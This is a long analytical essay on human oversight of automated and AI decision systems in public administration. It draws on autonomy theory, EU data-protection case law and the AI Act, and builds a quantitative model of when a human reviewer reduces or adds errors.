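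Older systems that follow rules written by programmers are also more predictable than learned ones. The European Commission's impact assessment described them as well suited to tasks that need high reliability, and stated that most AI systems in 2021 were of this type. The share has probably fallen since language models came into general use. Rule-based systems can still be as complex as learned ones. A program that encodes a country's benefits law, for example, may contain thousands of rules that affect each other. Its users may find it just as hard to understand as a learned model, even though it lacks a learned model's opacity.

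This counter-argument is weaker for images and weaker still for open-ended text. Rudin accepts that deep learning, the technique behind large learned models, brings major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can make even those systems partly interpretable. In 2018 she had not found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Nobody has a three-rule model that can summarise a medical file or answer a claimant's letter, so anyone who wants AI to do those tasks has to accept some opacity. Rudin also identifies a commercial obstacle to interpretable models, since a company that charges for each prediction has little to sell if its model is simple enough to fit on an index card.

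Rudin's argument is strongest for the kind of data that the city's eligibility score uses. Before the city appoints someone to supervise an opaque score, it could therefore ask the supplier to show that a simple one does worse. A simple score would still need an official to deal with the claimant who was in hospital, but the official could see from the rules that they don't take the hospital stay into account.

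## How oversight is supposed to protect human autonomy

*Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary on the AI Act from In Principle, derives the whole duty of oversight from respect for human autonomy. Whether that derivation works depends on what autonomy requires and on whose autonomy is at risk. Suppose an AI system stops a claimant's rent support because he missed an appointment, and an official restores it after learning that he was in hospital. She has prevented a harm, but it is less clear that she has protected his autonomy, since he decided nothing himself.

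### What a person needs in order to be autonomous

Philosophers dispute nearly every detail of autonomy, but four conditions recur in their accounts. The least controversial is competence, the ability to weigh reasons and control one's impulses well enough to act on one's conclusions. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) treat competence as a threshold. Adults above it have the full right to run their own lives, while people below it because of age or disability still have a right to take part in decisions that concern them.

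A competent person can still act on motives that are not really her own. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt explained this by arguing that people have wishes about their wishes. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving, and he governs himself to the extent that the second wish determines what he does. This account does not settle cases in which circumstances have shaped the second wish too. Jon Elster's example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he does not want them. After the benefits office has refused someone three times, he may likewise conclude that he never wanted its help.

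Autonomy also depends on having important choices to make. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit with enough food to live on, who can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. The remaining condition is that other people don't have arbitrary power over us. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On this view, a city that can stop a man's rent support without giving reasons has arbitrary power over him even in the months when it pays.

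Laitinen and Sahlgren add self-respect and the respect of others, because people whom everyone treats as incapable of running their own lives may come to believe they are. They also stress that losses of autonomy vary in degree. Following Charles Taylor, they count a restriction on religion as a serious loss and a red traffic light as hardly a loss at all.

Machines do not have autonomy in this sense. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, Prunkl examines the worry that people lose autonomy as machines gain it. Laitinen and Sahlgren call machine autonomy "functional autonomy", a capacity to operate without outside control that even bees and robot vacuum cleaners have. A vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a flat does not reduce its owner's autonomy. Likewise, a supervisor who reduces a machine's independence does not automatically give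 anyone more control over their own life. Supervision does that only if someone gains a choice or some protection from another person's power.

The rejected claimant keeps his competence and, for the most part, his motives. But his options shrink, perhaps drastically, and he is exposed to a power he cannot question. A correct rejection would narrow his options just as much, so his complaint about autonomy cannot be only that he lost money. It must be that the city made a mistake, or that it decided in a way that gave him no means of discovering a mistake and objecting.

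### Four groups with different things to lose

European policy documents rarely specify whose autonomy they mean. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, examined three of them from 2018 and 2019 and found that people appear only as abstractions, either the human in control or the human at risk. The expert guidelines of 2019 refer to "humans interacting with AI systems", which describes an official using the system better than a claimant who never saw it.

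A risk score in a criminal court can threaten the autonomy of the judge and the defendant in different ways. Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* points out that the judge may feel pressure to conform to the score, while the defendant is judged partly on the behaviour of other people with similar profiles. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. Users of AI and the public also have their own interests.

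| Whose autonomy | What AI may take from them | The protection that oversight promises |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subjects: people about whom someone decides with the help of AI | Options, and security against arbitrary power | A hearing on the individual case, and reasons they can contest |
| Users of a system | Motives of their own, and control over what they delegate | The power to refuse or switch off, and protection from manipulation |
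| Professionals whose judgement a system guides | Room to form a judgement and act on it | The power to override |
| The public | Collective control over how institutions decide | The power to withdraw a system |

### Decision subjects: a hearing and reasons

The argument for a hearing rests on the old idea that justice sometimes requires judging the particular case, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. Aristotle observed that general rules cannot correctly settle some matters of human conduct. A scoring model cannot provide this kind of justice, because it gives two people with the same entries the same score whatever else is true of them, while a caseworker can ask about things that are not on the form. More data would let the model sort people into smaller groups, but it would still treat everyone in a group alike.

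Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give the example of a teacher whose student keeps failing. The teacher talks to the student, learns of an undiagnosed illness or of younger siblings who need care at home, and offers a later deadline or another kind of test. Sales (2025), a British judge, lists a loss of responsiveness to individual circumstances among the main risks of automated government. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, goes further and argues that predictive algorithms in court are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from patterns in a population, whereas the law's has come from carefully evaluating the person concerned.

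Laitinen and Sahlgren think this worry is misguided, since everyone generalises, often rightly. In their view, a system treats people as individuals if its information captures the morally relevant facts in enough detail and reasonable people would accept the use of that information. By this standard, a score that took account of hospital stays could treat the claimant better than a hurried official who sorts applicants into types. This reply works only for facts that somebody thought to record, while a hearing is most useful for facts that nobody anticipated. In ordinary cases, though, the official mostly applies her own rule of thumb, and two claimants with the same story may get different answers from two officials.

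*A Right to a Human Decision*, by the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), retells a case that the data scientist Cathy O'Neil publicized. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. The case supports human review, but Taylor got that review by luck, since she had no right to it.

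The AI Act's oversight rules would not give a person a hearing when an AI system decides against them. *In Principle* gives the example of a system that decides on pay rises. Its supervisor checks that the results as a whole keep to some level of parity but never looks at an individual decision, so an employee refused a rise would have no hearing.

Laitinen and Sahlgren cite Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, who argue that respect for autonomy requires giving people the information they need to understand their situation and act on their own values. This duty is clearest when a system has restricted what someone can do and the information would reduce the damage. If the claimant learns that late rent payments counted against him, he can produce a bank statement, look for a cheaper flat or accept the result.

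Software can print the reasons for a decision in a letter, so giving reasons does not require a human supervisor. A supervisor becomes necessary when the person affected disputes those reasons, because somebody must have the authority to change the result. Neither the letter nor the supervisor helps that person much if the reasons are false, as explanations of an opaque system can be.

### Users: refusal and protection from manipulation

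People who choose to use an AI system are in some respects their own supervisors. Laitinen and Sahlgren cite "meta-autonomy", the power to decide which decisions to hand over. They argue that handing over a task can itself be an autonomous act if nobody has forced or tricked the user into it, and that it may free time for things the user cares about more. They also quote John Danaher's point that people are not legally or morally compelled to use AI assistants. This is true of a music app, but employees usually cannot refuse the software that plans their shifts, and a claimant cannot take his application to another city.

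Users must also notice an influence to refuse it. They can ignore an open recommendation, but manipulation, in the definition Laitinen and Sahlgren take from Daniel Susser and colleagues, is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. In an experiment published in 2014, researchers changed the balance of positive and negative posts in the feeds of Facebook users without their knowledge. Those who saw mostly negative posts went on to write more negative posts themselves. People planned and monitored the experiment and could have stopped it at any time. A supervisor who works for the operator offers little protection against an effect the operator wants. The AI Act bans the worst forms of manipulation.

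In less extreme cases, a control that users operate themselves may do more to protect their autonomy than a supervisor. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe a gaming addict who is trying to stop while a recommender keeps offering him new games. The system records what he clicks on but not what he would like to want, a difference that Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires captures. A setting that lets him block such suggestions gives his wish to stop some effect.

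Protecting users from themselves raises another difficulty, because the supervisor overrides their choices in the name of autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren allow such paternalism only if the person faces a substantial and preventable harm, the interference is very likely to prevent it, the benefits outweigh the risks, and no less restrictive measure would work. A moderator who interrupts a conversation about suicide could meet all four conditions, but one who stops an adult from booking an expensive holiday could not.

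### Professionals: room for their own judgement

Oversight rules bear most directly on the autonomy of the official, the judge and the doctor, because they hold the power to override the system. How much of their autonomy this power preserves depends on whether they can still form a view independently of the system. Baum and Laux distinguish complementary intelligence, in which person and machine reach their judgements separately, from hybrid intelligence, in which the person's thinking depends on the machine. A radiologist who reads a mammogram herself and considers the patient's history, as well as the areas the software has flagged, is an example of complementary intelligence. A surgeon whose display projects hidden structures onto the patient's body is an example of hybrid intelligence, because his judgement could not have the same content without the display. He can still reject what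 he sees, but he has less independent judgement to check it against.

It is also doubtful whether a professional's discretion is human autonomy in the full sense. A judge who departs from a risk score is deciding about the defendant's life, and the law gives her that freedom for his benefit and the public's. She loses autonomy of her own when she has to act against her conscience, or when her work is reduced to approving results she had no part in reaching, but that loss is different from the defendant's.

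In *State v. Loomis* (2016), human oversight preserved the judge's discretion but did not let the defendant see how an algorithm had turned his answers into a score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was ruling on the use of COMPAS, the risk tool that Rudin criticised. As Huq reports, the court held that the score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community, so a human judge must still be involved. The defendant had complained that he could not properly examine the algorithm and that it relied on data about groups. The court rejected his challenge, reasoning that the tool used only public data and data he had supplied, which he could deny or explain.

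Oversight may even make a professional's position worse. Koulu doubts that it is reasonable to make the human controller responsible for ethical AI when people are often poor at monitoring automation. She cites Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the operator nearest to the machine, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Someone in that position gains a duty and a risk of punishment but little more control.

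### The public: collective power over a system

A community can also want a say in whether machines decide at all. *Asking the right questions* (2025), a paper on governance, argues that AI systems increasingly shape the conditions of everyday decisions as well as their outcomes, and that free and informed choice is central to democratic participation. The paper therefore places part of the responsibility for autonomy on the organisations that define, design and introduce these systems. An individual supervisor becomes involved too late to influence most of the choices these organisations make.

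*In Principle* cites Article 79 of the AI Act, under which a national authority can order a system off the market if it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does not comply with the Act. This protects the public from unlawful systems, but it gives citizens no vote on a lawful system they dislike. To give them more control, a city would have to justify a system before introducing it, show evidence that the planned supervision works, and submit the justification and evidence for public approval.

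Collective control can conflict with good results. Huq writes that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for identifying defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to human choices, which found defective pipes far less often. If autonomy includes a community's right to make mistakes, Flint's residents exercised it. The change went against the interests of households whose defective pipes stayed in the ground longer, and some of them may have opposed it.

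### The legal right to a human decision

Huq traces the right to a human decision in European law to a French law of 1978. It barred courts from basing any appraisal of human conduct on automatic processing that describes a person's profile or personality, and a second clause dealt with administrative decisions. Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 then required every member state to create a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if they evaluated aspects of a person's personality or conduct and had legal or other significant effects on that person.

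Neither law had much effect in practice. Lee Bygrave, a specialist in data protection, called the right in Article 15 a "house of cards", and the one German decision that seems to have touched on it placed credit scoring outside its scope. Huq also found little evidence of why legislators had adopted it. Bygrave's explanation was that automation can diminish the part people play in important decisions, which Huq dismisses as a tautology. Huq's dismissal is a little harsh, since playing a part in decisions about oneself is a recognisable element of autonomy. But Bygrave's phrase could refer to either the officials who decide or the people they decide about.

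Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, replaced Article 15 with a directly enforceable rule. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions, which a city would probably need, must contain its own suitable safeguards.

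These safeguards suit a decision subject better than Article 14 of the AI Act does, because he can start the review himself and take part in it. Their weakness is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Huq cites guidance from the EU's data protection working party under which a decision falls outside Article 22 if a person reviews it meaningfully and takes account of other factors. An official who looks at the score before the letter goes out may therefore end the claimant's right to a human review afterwards. He loses little if she looks carefully. If she only glances at the score, Article 22 should still apply, but he would have to find out how she reviewed it.

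The EU Court of Justice dealt with opacity in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the rules under which airlines pass passenger data to the authorities, who search it for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court upheld the scheme on strict conditions, including that officials individually review every match by non-automated means before anyone acts on it. This was needed because, in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people identified by the automated search turned out on such review to be false matches.

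The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review. It reasoned that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, and the passenger could then lose the right to an effective remedy in court. The Court required people to fix the criteria in advance and a reviewer to check the results against them. Unlike the usual argument for oversight, this approach does not rely on the reviewer to make up for an opaque system.

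In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. The applicant asked the agency for an explanation. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. Had the Court agreed, only the bank would have had a duty to explain the decision, and it lacked the information to do so. That could have left Article 22 without practical effect. The Court instead held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

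Under the ruling, the scoring in the rent claim may count as the decision if officials nearly always follow the score, and the protection still applies even if a person signs the letter. The ruling also reverses the earlier position under Article 15, when the German decision had excluded credit scores.

Corrêa and colleagues read both judgments as linking human intervention to fairness. The Court's reasoning seems closer to Pettit's concern with arbitrary power than to the idea that officials should have the last word. In each case, the Court objected that an institution could act against someone who had no effective way to challenge it.

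Legislators have since moved to loosen these limits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, relaxed the rule in a June 2025 law. Before it passed, Summers (2025) warned in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* that the bill would "quietly water down" an already imperfect safeguard.

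### Whether a human decider makes the difference

Letting an official override an algorithm's score does not give the claimant control over the decision. He gets either the outcome the official thinks is right or the one the machine calculated. Giving the official more power could even make the claimant more dependent on her goodwill, like the slave in Pettit's example, who is still subject to his master's will even when the master is kind.

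A person can gain control over his life from a decision that somebody else makes. A tenant is more secure if his landlord needs a court order to evict him than if the landlord can just change the locks, even though the tenant doesn't make the decision in either case. The court hearing helps because the tenant can take part, the judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can correct her. Human oversight of an AI system can protect a claimant in the same way if he can ask for it, add facts and appeal the result. If a city supervises the system only for its own purposes, it may make fewer errors, but it still has about as much power over him as before.

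Huq raises a different objection, that human deciders are no better than machines in the respects that matter. He considers whether a general right to a human decision could rest on accuracy, on the subject's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, on the quality of the state's reasoning, or on wider social effects, and concludes that none of these is enough. Human minds are opaque too, and people shape every machine decision when they choose the data and the goal. In his view, human and machine decisions differ in when people take part. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality.

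This is persuasive against a right that covers everything, but Huq's own exceptions allow a narrower one. He would keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgement or where there is nothing suitable to predict. Benefits offices make many small moral judgements, such as whether a stay in hospital excuses a missed appointment. Corrêa and colleagues add that a person can be answerable for a decision in a way that a machine cannot, because the law can make a person compensate the victim, and the prospect of liability can deter carelessness. Koulu's worry about the nearest operator suggests that the city should bear most of that liability, since it chose the system and set the official's workload.

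Some people would rather have a machine decide their case than a person. A claimant may find it humiliating to explain his debts to a stranger, or he may have met prejudice from officials before. Human review also means that one more person reads his file, and Laitinen and Sahlgren count control over personal information among the things that autonomy depends on. If oversight is meant to protect his autonomy, his preference ought to count, which is a reason to offer an individual hearing rather than require one.

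Article 22 allows this through its exception for consent, but consent means little if the alternative is a six-month wait. Huq also leaves open whether a welfare agency could rely on that exception at all. A claimant's preference also cannot determine how closely the city monitors the system as a whole, because the system's errors affect people who never complain.

The argument from dignity does not depend on better outcomes. Laitinen and Sahlgren regard autonomy as part of human dignity and hold that a system should not "send a message" that a person is incapable of self-determination. On this view, a man who may lose his home deserves the attention of someone who can understand what that means, even if it changes nothing. They also argue that present-day machines cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. An AI system ought not to obstruct human autonomy in the same sense that a clock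 ought to show the right time, but the duties belong to the people who design and use the system. Those people can show respect by building a fair system and answering complaints properly, so the argument does not require a human to make each decision.

Concern for dignity counts heavily against a reviewer who signs without reading. Koulu suggests that policymakers may value humans in the loop partly because their presence makes decisions seem legitimate, whether or not they can monitor the system. Such a signature leads the claimant to believe that someone has considered his case when nobody has, which is disrespectful even if the score was right. Protecting dignity can also do harm where the machine is more accurate. If replacing it with officials meant that 50 more households a year wrongly lost their rent support, those households would be harmed so that everyone could be treated with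 respect. A city could avoid much of that conflict by using the score to approve the clear cases and letting claimants speak to an official before it refuses them.

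## When a human supervisor reduces harm: conditions and a calculation

A human supervisor can reduce harm only if she is in a position to do the job. Even then, she will overturn some correct outputs as well as some errors. Whether she reduces harm on balance depends on how often she does each, how much damage the system's errors and her own wrong corrections do, and what her time costs.

### What an effective supervisor needs

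Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor is effective if and only if she has the power to affect the outcome, adequate understanding of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They treat reducing risk as the goal of oversight and leave human autonomy as a goal that others might add.

The supervisor's power to intervene has to be real. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that she can disregard its output and report the problem to the provider. She has no real power if the stop button is broken or her office ignores her corrections by default. Understanding means knowing that something is about to go wrong and which action would prevent it. She can be ignorant of much else, and the knowledge she needs may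 be social or legal rather than technical.

Self-control fails if the supervisor is badly short of sleep, or if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, as it might when watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles. Intentions can fail through malice; for example, a racist who supervises university admissions could mark down applicants of colour. Ordinary incentives can also make intentions fail, because staff who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand.

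On this account, anyone with power, understanding and self-control is morally responsible for the result, so being effective means being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. An official who lacks power or understanding cannot be effective, and it would be unfair to blame her when the system fails.

Sterz and colleagues find most of these conditions in Article 14 of the AI Act. The stop button and the right to override correspond to power and self-control, and the duties on monitoring and interpretation correspond to understanding. Almost nothing in the article corresponds to intentions. The article also covers the system's output but not its input, which matters to a caseworker who can see a low score but not the empty register field that caused it. The Verfassungsblog essay objects that the article presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in human supervisors.

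The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, restated the four conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It also listed twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed, grouped by whether they concern the technology, human behaviour or the interaction between the two. Most of them also match one of the four conditions.

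| Condition | Assumptions that the EDPS calls flawed |
|---|---|
| Power to affect the outcome | Supervisors have the authority to decide. They have suitable means to override the system. |
| Adequate understanding | Systems operate only in the conditions their designers expected. They hand unusual cases to a person. Transparency and explanations improve oversight. Supervisors know what to do. |
| Self-control | Automation does not influence human judgement. Supervisors are able to do the task. |
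| Fitting intentions | Supervisors have intentions that fit the role. |
| None: about oversight as a whole | A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. People and machines work better together. Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. |

The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a case. For example, when England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for domestic violence. The EDPS also broadens the condition of self-control to "agency", which a supervisor lacks if she fears the consequences of overriding the system. This seems sensible, since an alert caseworker who expects trouble from her manager may let through as many errors as a drowsy one.

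Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. The last row of the table raises the same problem. Nobody can tell from a supervisor's training and powers alone whether she and the system do better together than the system does by itself.

### When review pays

Take a system whose outputs are either right or wrong, and a supervisor who reviews each one before it takes effect. Six quantities matter:

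- p, the share of outputs that are wrong;
- d, the chance that she catches and corrects a wrong output;
- f, the chance that she wrongly overrides a right one;
- H, the harm that an uncorrected wrong output does;
- G, the harm that a wrong override does;
- c, the cost of one review, in the same units as the harms.

Without review, the expected harm of a decision is p·H. With review, the errors she misses contribute p·(1 − d)·H, her wrong overrides contribute (1 − p)·f·G, and the review itself costs c. Review therefore reduces expected harm when

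p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·G + c.

Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year with such a system. The supervisor catches 40% of the wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 4% of the right ones. Suppose also that missing a wrong output and overriding a right one are equally harmful, and leave out the cost of her time for now.

| | 5% of outputs wrong | 20% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 2,000 |
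| Errors she corrects | 200 | 800 |
| Errors she adds | 380 | 320 |
| Errors after review | 680 | 1,520 |

Her skill is the same in both columns. But at a 5% error rate, she reviews 9,500 right outputs and only 500 wrong ones, so even a small rate of wrong overrides does more harm than her catches prevent. The break-even error rate is (f·G + c)/(d·H + f·G), which here is 0.04/0.44, or about 9%.

If a missed error does five times the harm of a wrong override, break-even falls to about 2%. A ratio like that is plausible where the supervisor reviews only refusals. She catches wrongful refusals, which can make people lose their homes, and her own mistakes grant support to people who don't qualify, which mainly costs the city money. If she can also turn approvals into refusals, some of her mistakes will be wrongful refusals. An office could therefore reduce harm more with the same supervisor by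 letting her overturn only refusals.

Checking also takes the supervisor's time. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts based on company accounts. It was told to count a full check as 27 minutes and an escaped error as ten hours, so checking everything was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts were wrong. When told the true error rate, the model nearly always checked either every draft or none, and it switched between the two near 4.5%. That threshold is right only for a reviewer who catches every error and adds none. With the same time figures and equal harms, the benefits supervisor would need an error rate of about 19% to justify checking everything.

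It is fairly common to assume a perfect reviewer. For example, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which works out which cases a system should pass to people, assumes that the people are always right and leaves imperfect reviewers to later work. Under this assumption, d is 100% and f is zero, so free review cannot do harm at any system error rate. A manager who relied on it would expect review at a 5% error rate to remove all 500 errors, but review would actually add 180.

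### How readily a supervisor should override

The rates d and f are linked, because a supervisor who overrides more readily catches more errors but also spoils more right outputs. Psychologists analyse this trade-off with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to distinguish right and wrong outputs from the amount of evidence she wants before overriding. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. In the theory's simplest form, the best policy is to override only if the evidence is at least (1 − p)·G/(p·H) times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one.

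If the harms are equal, that threshold is 19 at an error rate of 5% and 4 at 20%. The benefits supervisor overrides 40% of wrong outputs and 4% of right ones, a ratio of 10, so her overrides reduce harm at a 20% error rate but increase it at 5%. With the same ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the best cutoff for overriding at a 5% error rate, she would correct about 55 errors and add about 30. To achieve that small gain, she would have to leave almost nine in ten errors uncorrected, and her employer might well think she wasn't doing her job.

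A second reviewer can help more. Suppose two people with her rates judge each case separately, and the office overrides the system only if both want to. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 16% of wrong outputs and wrongly override 0.16% of right ones. At an error rate of 5%, they correct 80 errors and add about 15, but use twice the staff time. The EDPS recommends this "four-eyes principle" for critical decisions, and notes that reviewers who don't know each other's verdict are less likely to be biased by it.

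Reviewing fewer cases can also remove more harm. If the system can pick out 1,000 doubtful decisions, a quarter of which are wrong, the supervisor would correct 100 errors and add 30. That is a net gain of 70, compared with a net loss of 180 from reviewing the whole caseload. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) develops a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The rule weighs the remaining risk against the cost of review and the number of reviewers available. This approach depends on the system flagging the decisions that are most likely to be wrong. The EDPS warns that a system may not hand a case over even when it registers high uncertainty, because nobody gave it a way to do so. Appeals are another way to select cases, since claimants often know facts the system missed, but people who don't appeal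 don't benefit.

### Where the four properties enter

Because AI systems are unpredictable, the office may not know the error rate p. Suppose that after a software update it is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. Reviewing every decision would add 312 errors in the first case and remove 480 in the second, an average reduction of 84 errors. If the office first examined a sample to learn the error rate, and reviewed everything only if the rate was 20%, the average reduction would be 240. After an update, carefully examining a few hundred decisions may therefore be more useful than quickly reviewing all of them.

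Opacity lowers d because the supervisor has less to check a score against. It may also raise f if she corrects for a fact that the score already includes. Complexity lowers d because some faults look normal in each file and show up only when someone compares many files, as when the scoring program misreads a register code.

Speed can weaken review in two ways. If the supervisor has time for only a few cases but reviews those properly, the errors she corrects and the errors she adds fall in the same proportion, so review that helped before still helps, but less. If she rushes through every case, d falls but f may not, and review that used to help can start to do harm. When a system is partly autonomous, some corrections come after it has acted, and these remove only part of H.

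The quantities also affect each other. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which analyses limits on human review, points out that inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the remaining errors become harder to catch as a system improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models reviewers who choose how hard to work and are paid only for the accuracy of the final result. As the AI approaches perfection, a reviewer who does nothing earns almost as much as one who works hard, and the pay needed to keep reviewers working grows without limit. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that supervisors lose competence as AI takes over deciding cases, because people learn to judge cases by deciding them.

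Some employers respond by planting errors. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals into the X-ray images that security staff screen, and tells the staff at once whether they caught each one. This keeps the apparent error rate high enough to hold their attention, and it lets the employer measure d. A benefits office could do the same with invented files, though it would learn only how well its staff catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to invent.

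### Blind spots that people and machines share

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the system's errors she will catch. Suppose she and the system each decide 90% of cases correctly. If their errors are independent, she will be right about 90% of the cases the system gets wrong, but if she and the system err on the same cases, she will be right about none of them.

The supervisor's errors are likely to overlap with the system's wherever both rely on the same information. If half of the benefits system's errors come from mistakes in the population register, and the supervisor checks files against that register, she will confirm all of those errors. If she catches 40% of the rest, d, the share of all errors she catches, falls to 20%, and the break-even error rate rises from 9% to about 17%. Training a system on the past decisions of the office that supervises it also makes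 their errors overlap.

The forecasting data in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) show such an overlap. Human and language-model errors were positively correlated in both datasets, quite strongly in one. Instructing the models to reason differently from people, or to use other information, did not reliably remove the correlation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that if more than half of the information is shared, advice from a weak AI makes the supervisor's decisions worse than if she had worked alone, because she misuses advice that adds little to what she already knows.

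Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that people who received AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. An office that tracked only overall accuracy could therefore report an improvement while its supervisors were catching fewer errors. Lonkar recommends recording separately the errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the right outputs they change and the cases they pass on because they can't settle them. The first three are enough to estimate p, d and f, provided someone can later establish the right answer.

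Sometimes nobody can tell whether an override is right, because the standard for judging it is unsettled. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) imagines a provider that sells a system for choosing job interviewees and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups as the standard of fairness. It is unclear whether the employer's supervisor has to accept that standard. If she applies a different one, her override may be a correction by one standard and a mistake by the other. When the error is a missing digit in an income field, an auditor can measure p, d and f. When officials disagree about what a claimant deserves, they can still use the formula to work out what follows from each view, but not to decide which view is right.

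### Whether oversight is required

The calculation supports the claim that a given supervisor reduces harm under some conditions and increases it under others. This is weaker than the conclusion of the case for oversight, which is that a high-stakes system should run only with a human supervisor. Calling a supervisor "required" also implies that no other safeguard would work as well.

The documents behind the argument did not originally go that far. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) says that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. The European Commission endorsed this rule on the same day in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under the rule, other safeguards can partly replace oversight. Article 14 is stricter, since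 a provider of a high-risk system cannot avoid the duty to provide for oversight by testing more, although the oversight measures need only be proportionate to the risk.

| Safeguard | What it can improve | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Raises d, and lowers p if engineers find faults they could not see before | Facts that are not in the data |
| More testing | Reduces the uncertainty about p, and lowers p if the provider fixes what it finds | Changes after release |
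| Logging | Lets auditors measure p, d and f, and helps to reverse decisions | Harm done before anyone reads the log |
| Automated monitoring | Raises d and lowers c by pointing to suspect cases | Errors that leave no trace in the records |
| Liability | Gives the provider and the deployer a reason to lower p | Harm that money cannot repair |
| Not deploying the system | Removes the system's errors | The errors of whoever decides instead |

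Improving the system often prevents more errors than adding a reviewer. At an error rate of 20%, review cuts the office's errors from 2,000 to 1,520. If the supplier cleaned up its data and lowered the rate to 15%, the office would make 1,500 errors without a reviewer and 1,240 with one. Once the rate fell below 9%, reviewing every case would add more errors than it removed. A simple model would also raise d. The EDPS recommends such models where supervisors have no independent way to judge a decision, as with credit scores. It also says that accuracy and interpretability often conflict, but Rudin disputes this for data of this kind.

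Automated monitoring might replace much of the search for errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated reviews of American food-benefit cases, in which experienced staff look for caseworkers' mistakes before money goes out. Choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags that point to specific discrepancies. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, that four in five flags are right, and that checking a flag takes five minutes while searching one part of a case takes ten. The advantage held over a wide range of these assumed rates. The AI cannot flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. False flags take staff time but never lead to a wrong correction, so f is zero.

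*Flow-by-Flow* argues that having another AI do the checking only postpones the need for people, because that AI's work must be checked too, and so on until an accountable person does it. This is a good reason to keep people responsible for the system as a whole, but it does not show that a person must review every decision. The accountable person could check a sample of the checking AI's results.

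Liability works more slowly, and compensation two years later does little for someone who has already lost their home. The EDPS quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who argues that remedies after the event are insufficient because algorithmic decisions can do harm on a vast scale, some of it irreversible. Sampling logged decisions also finds errors only after the event, and people outside the sample may never learn that the system treated them wrongly.

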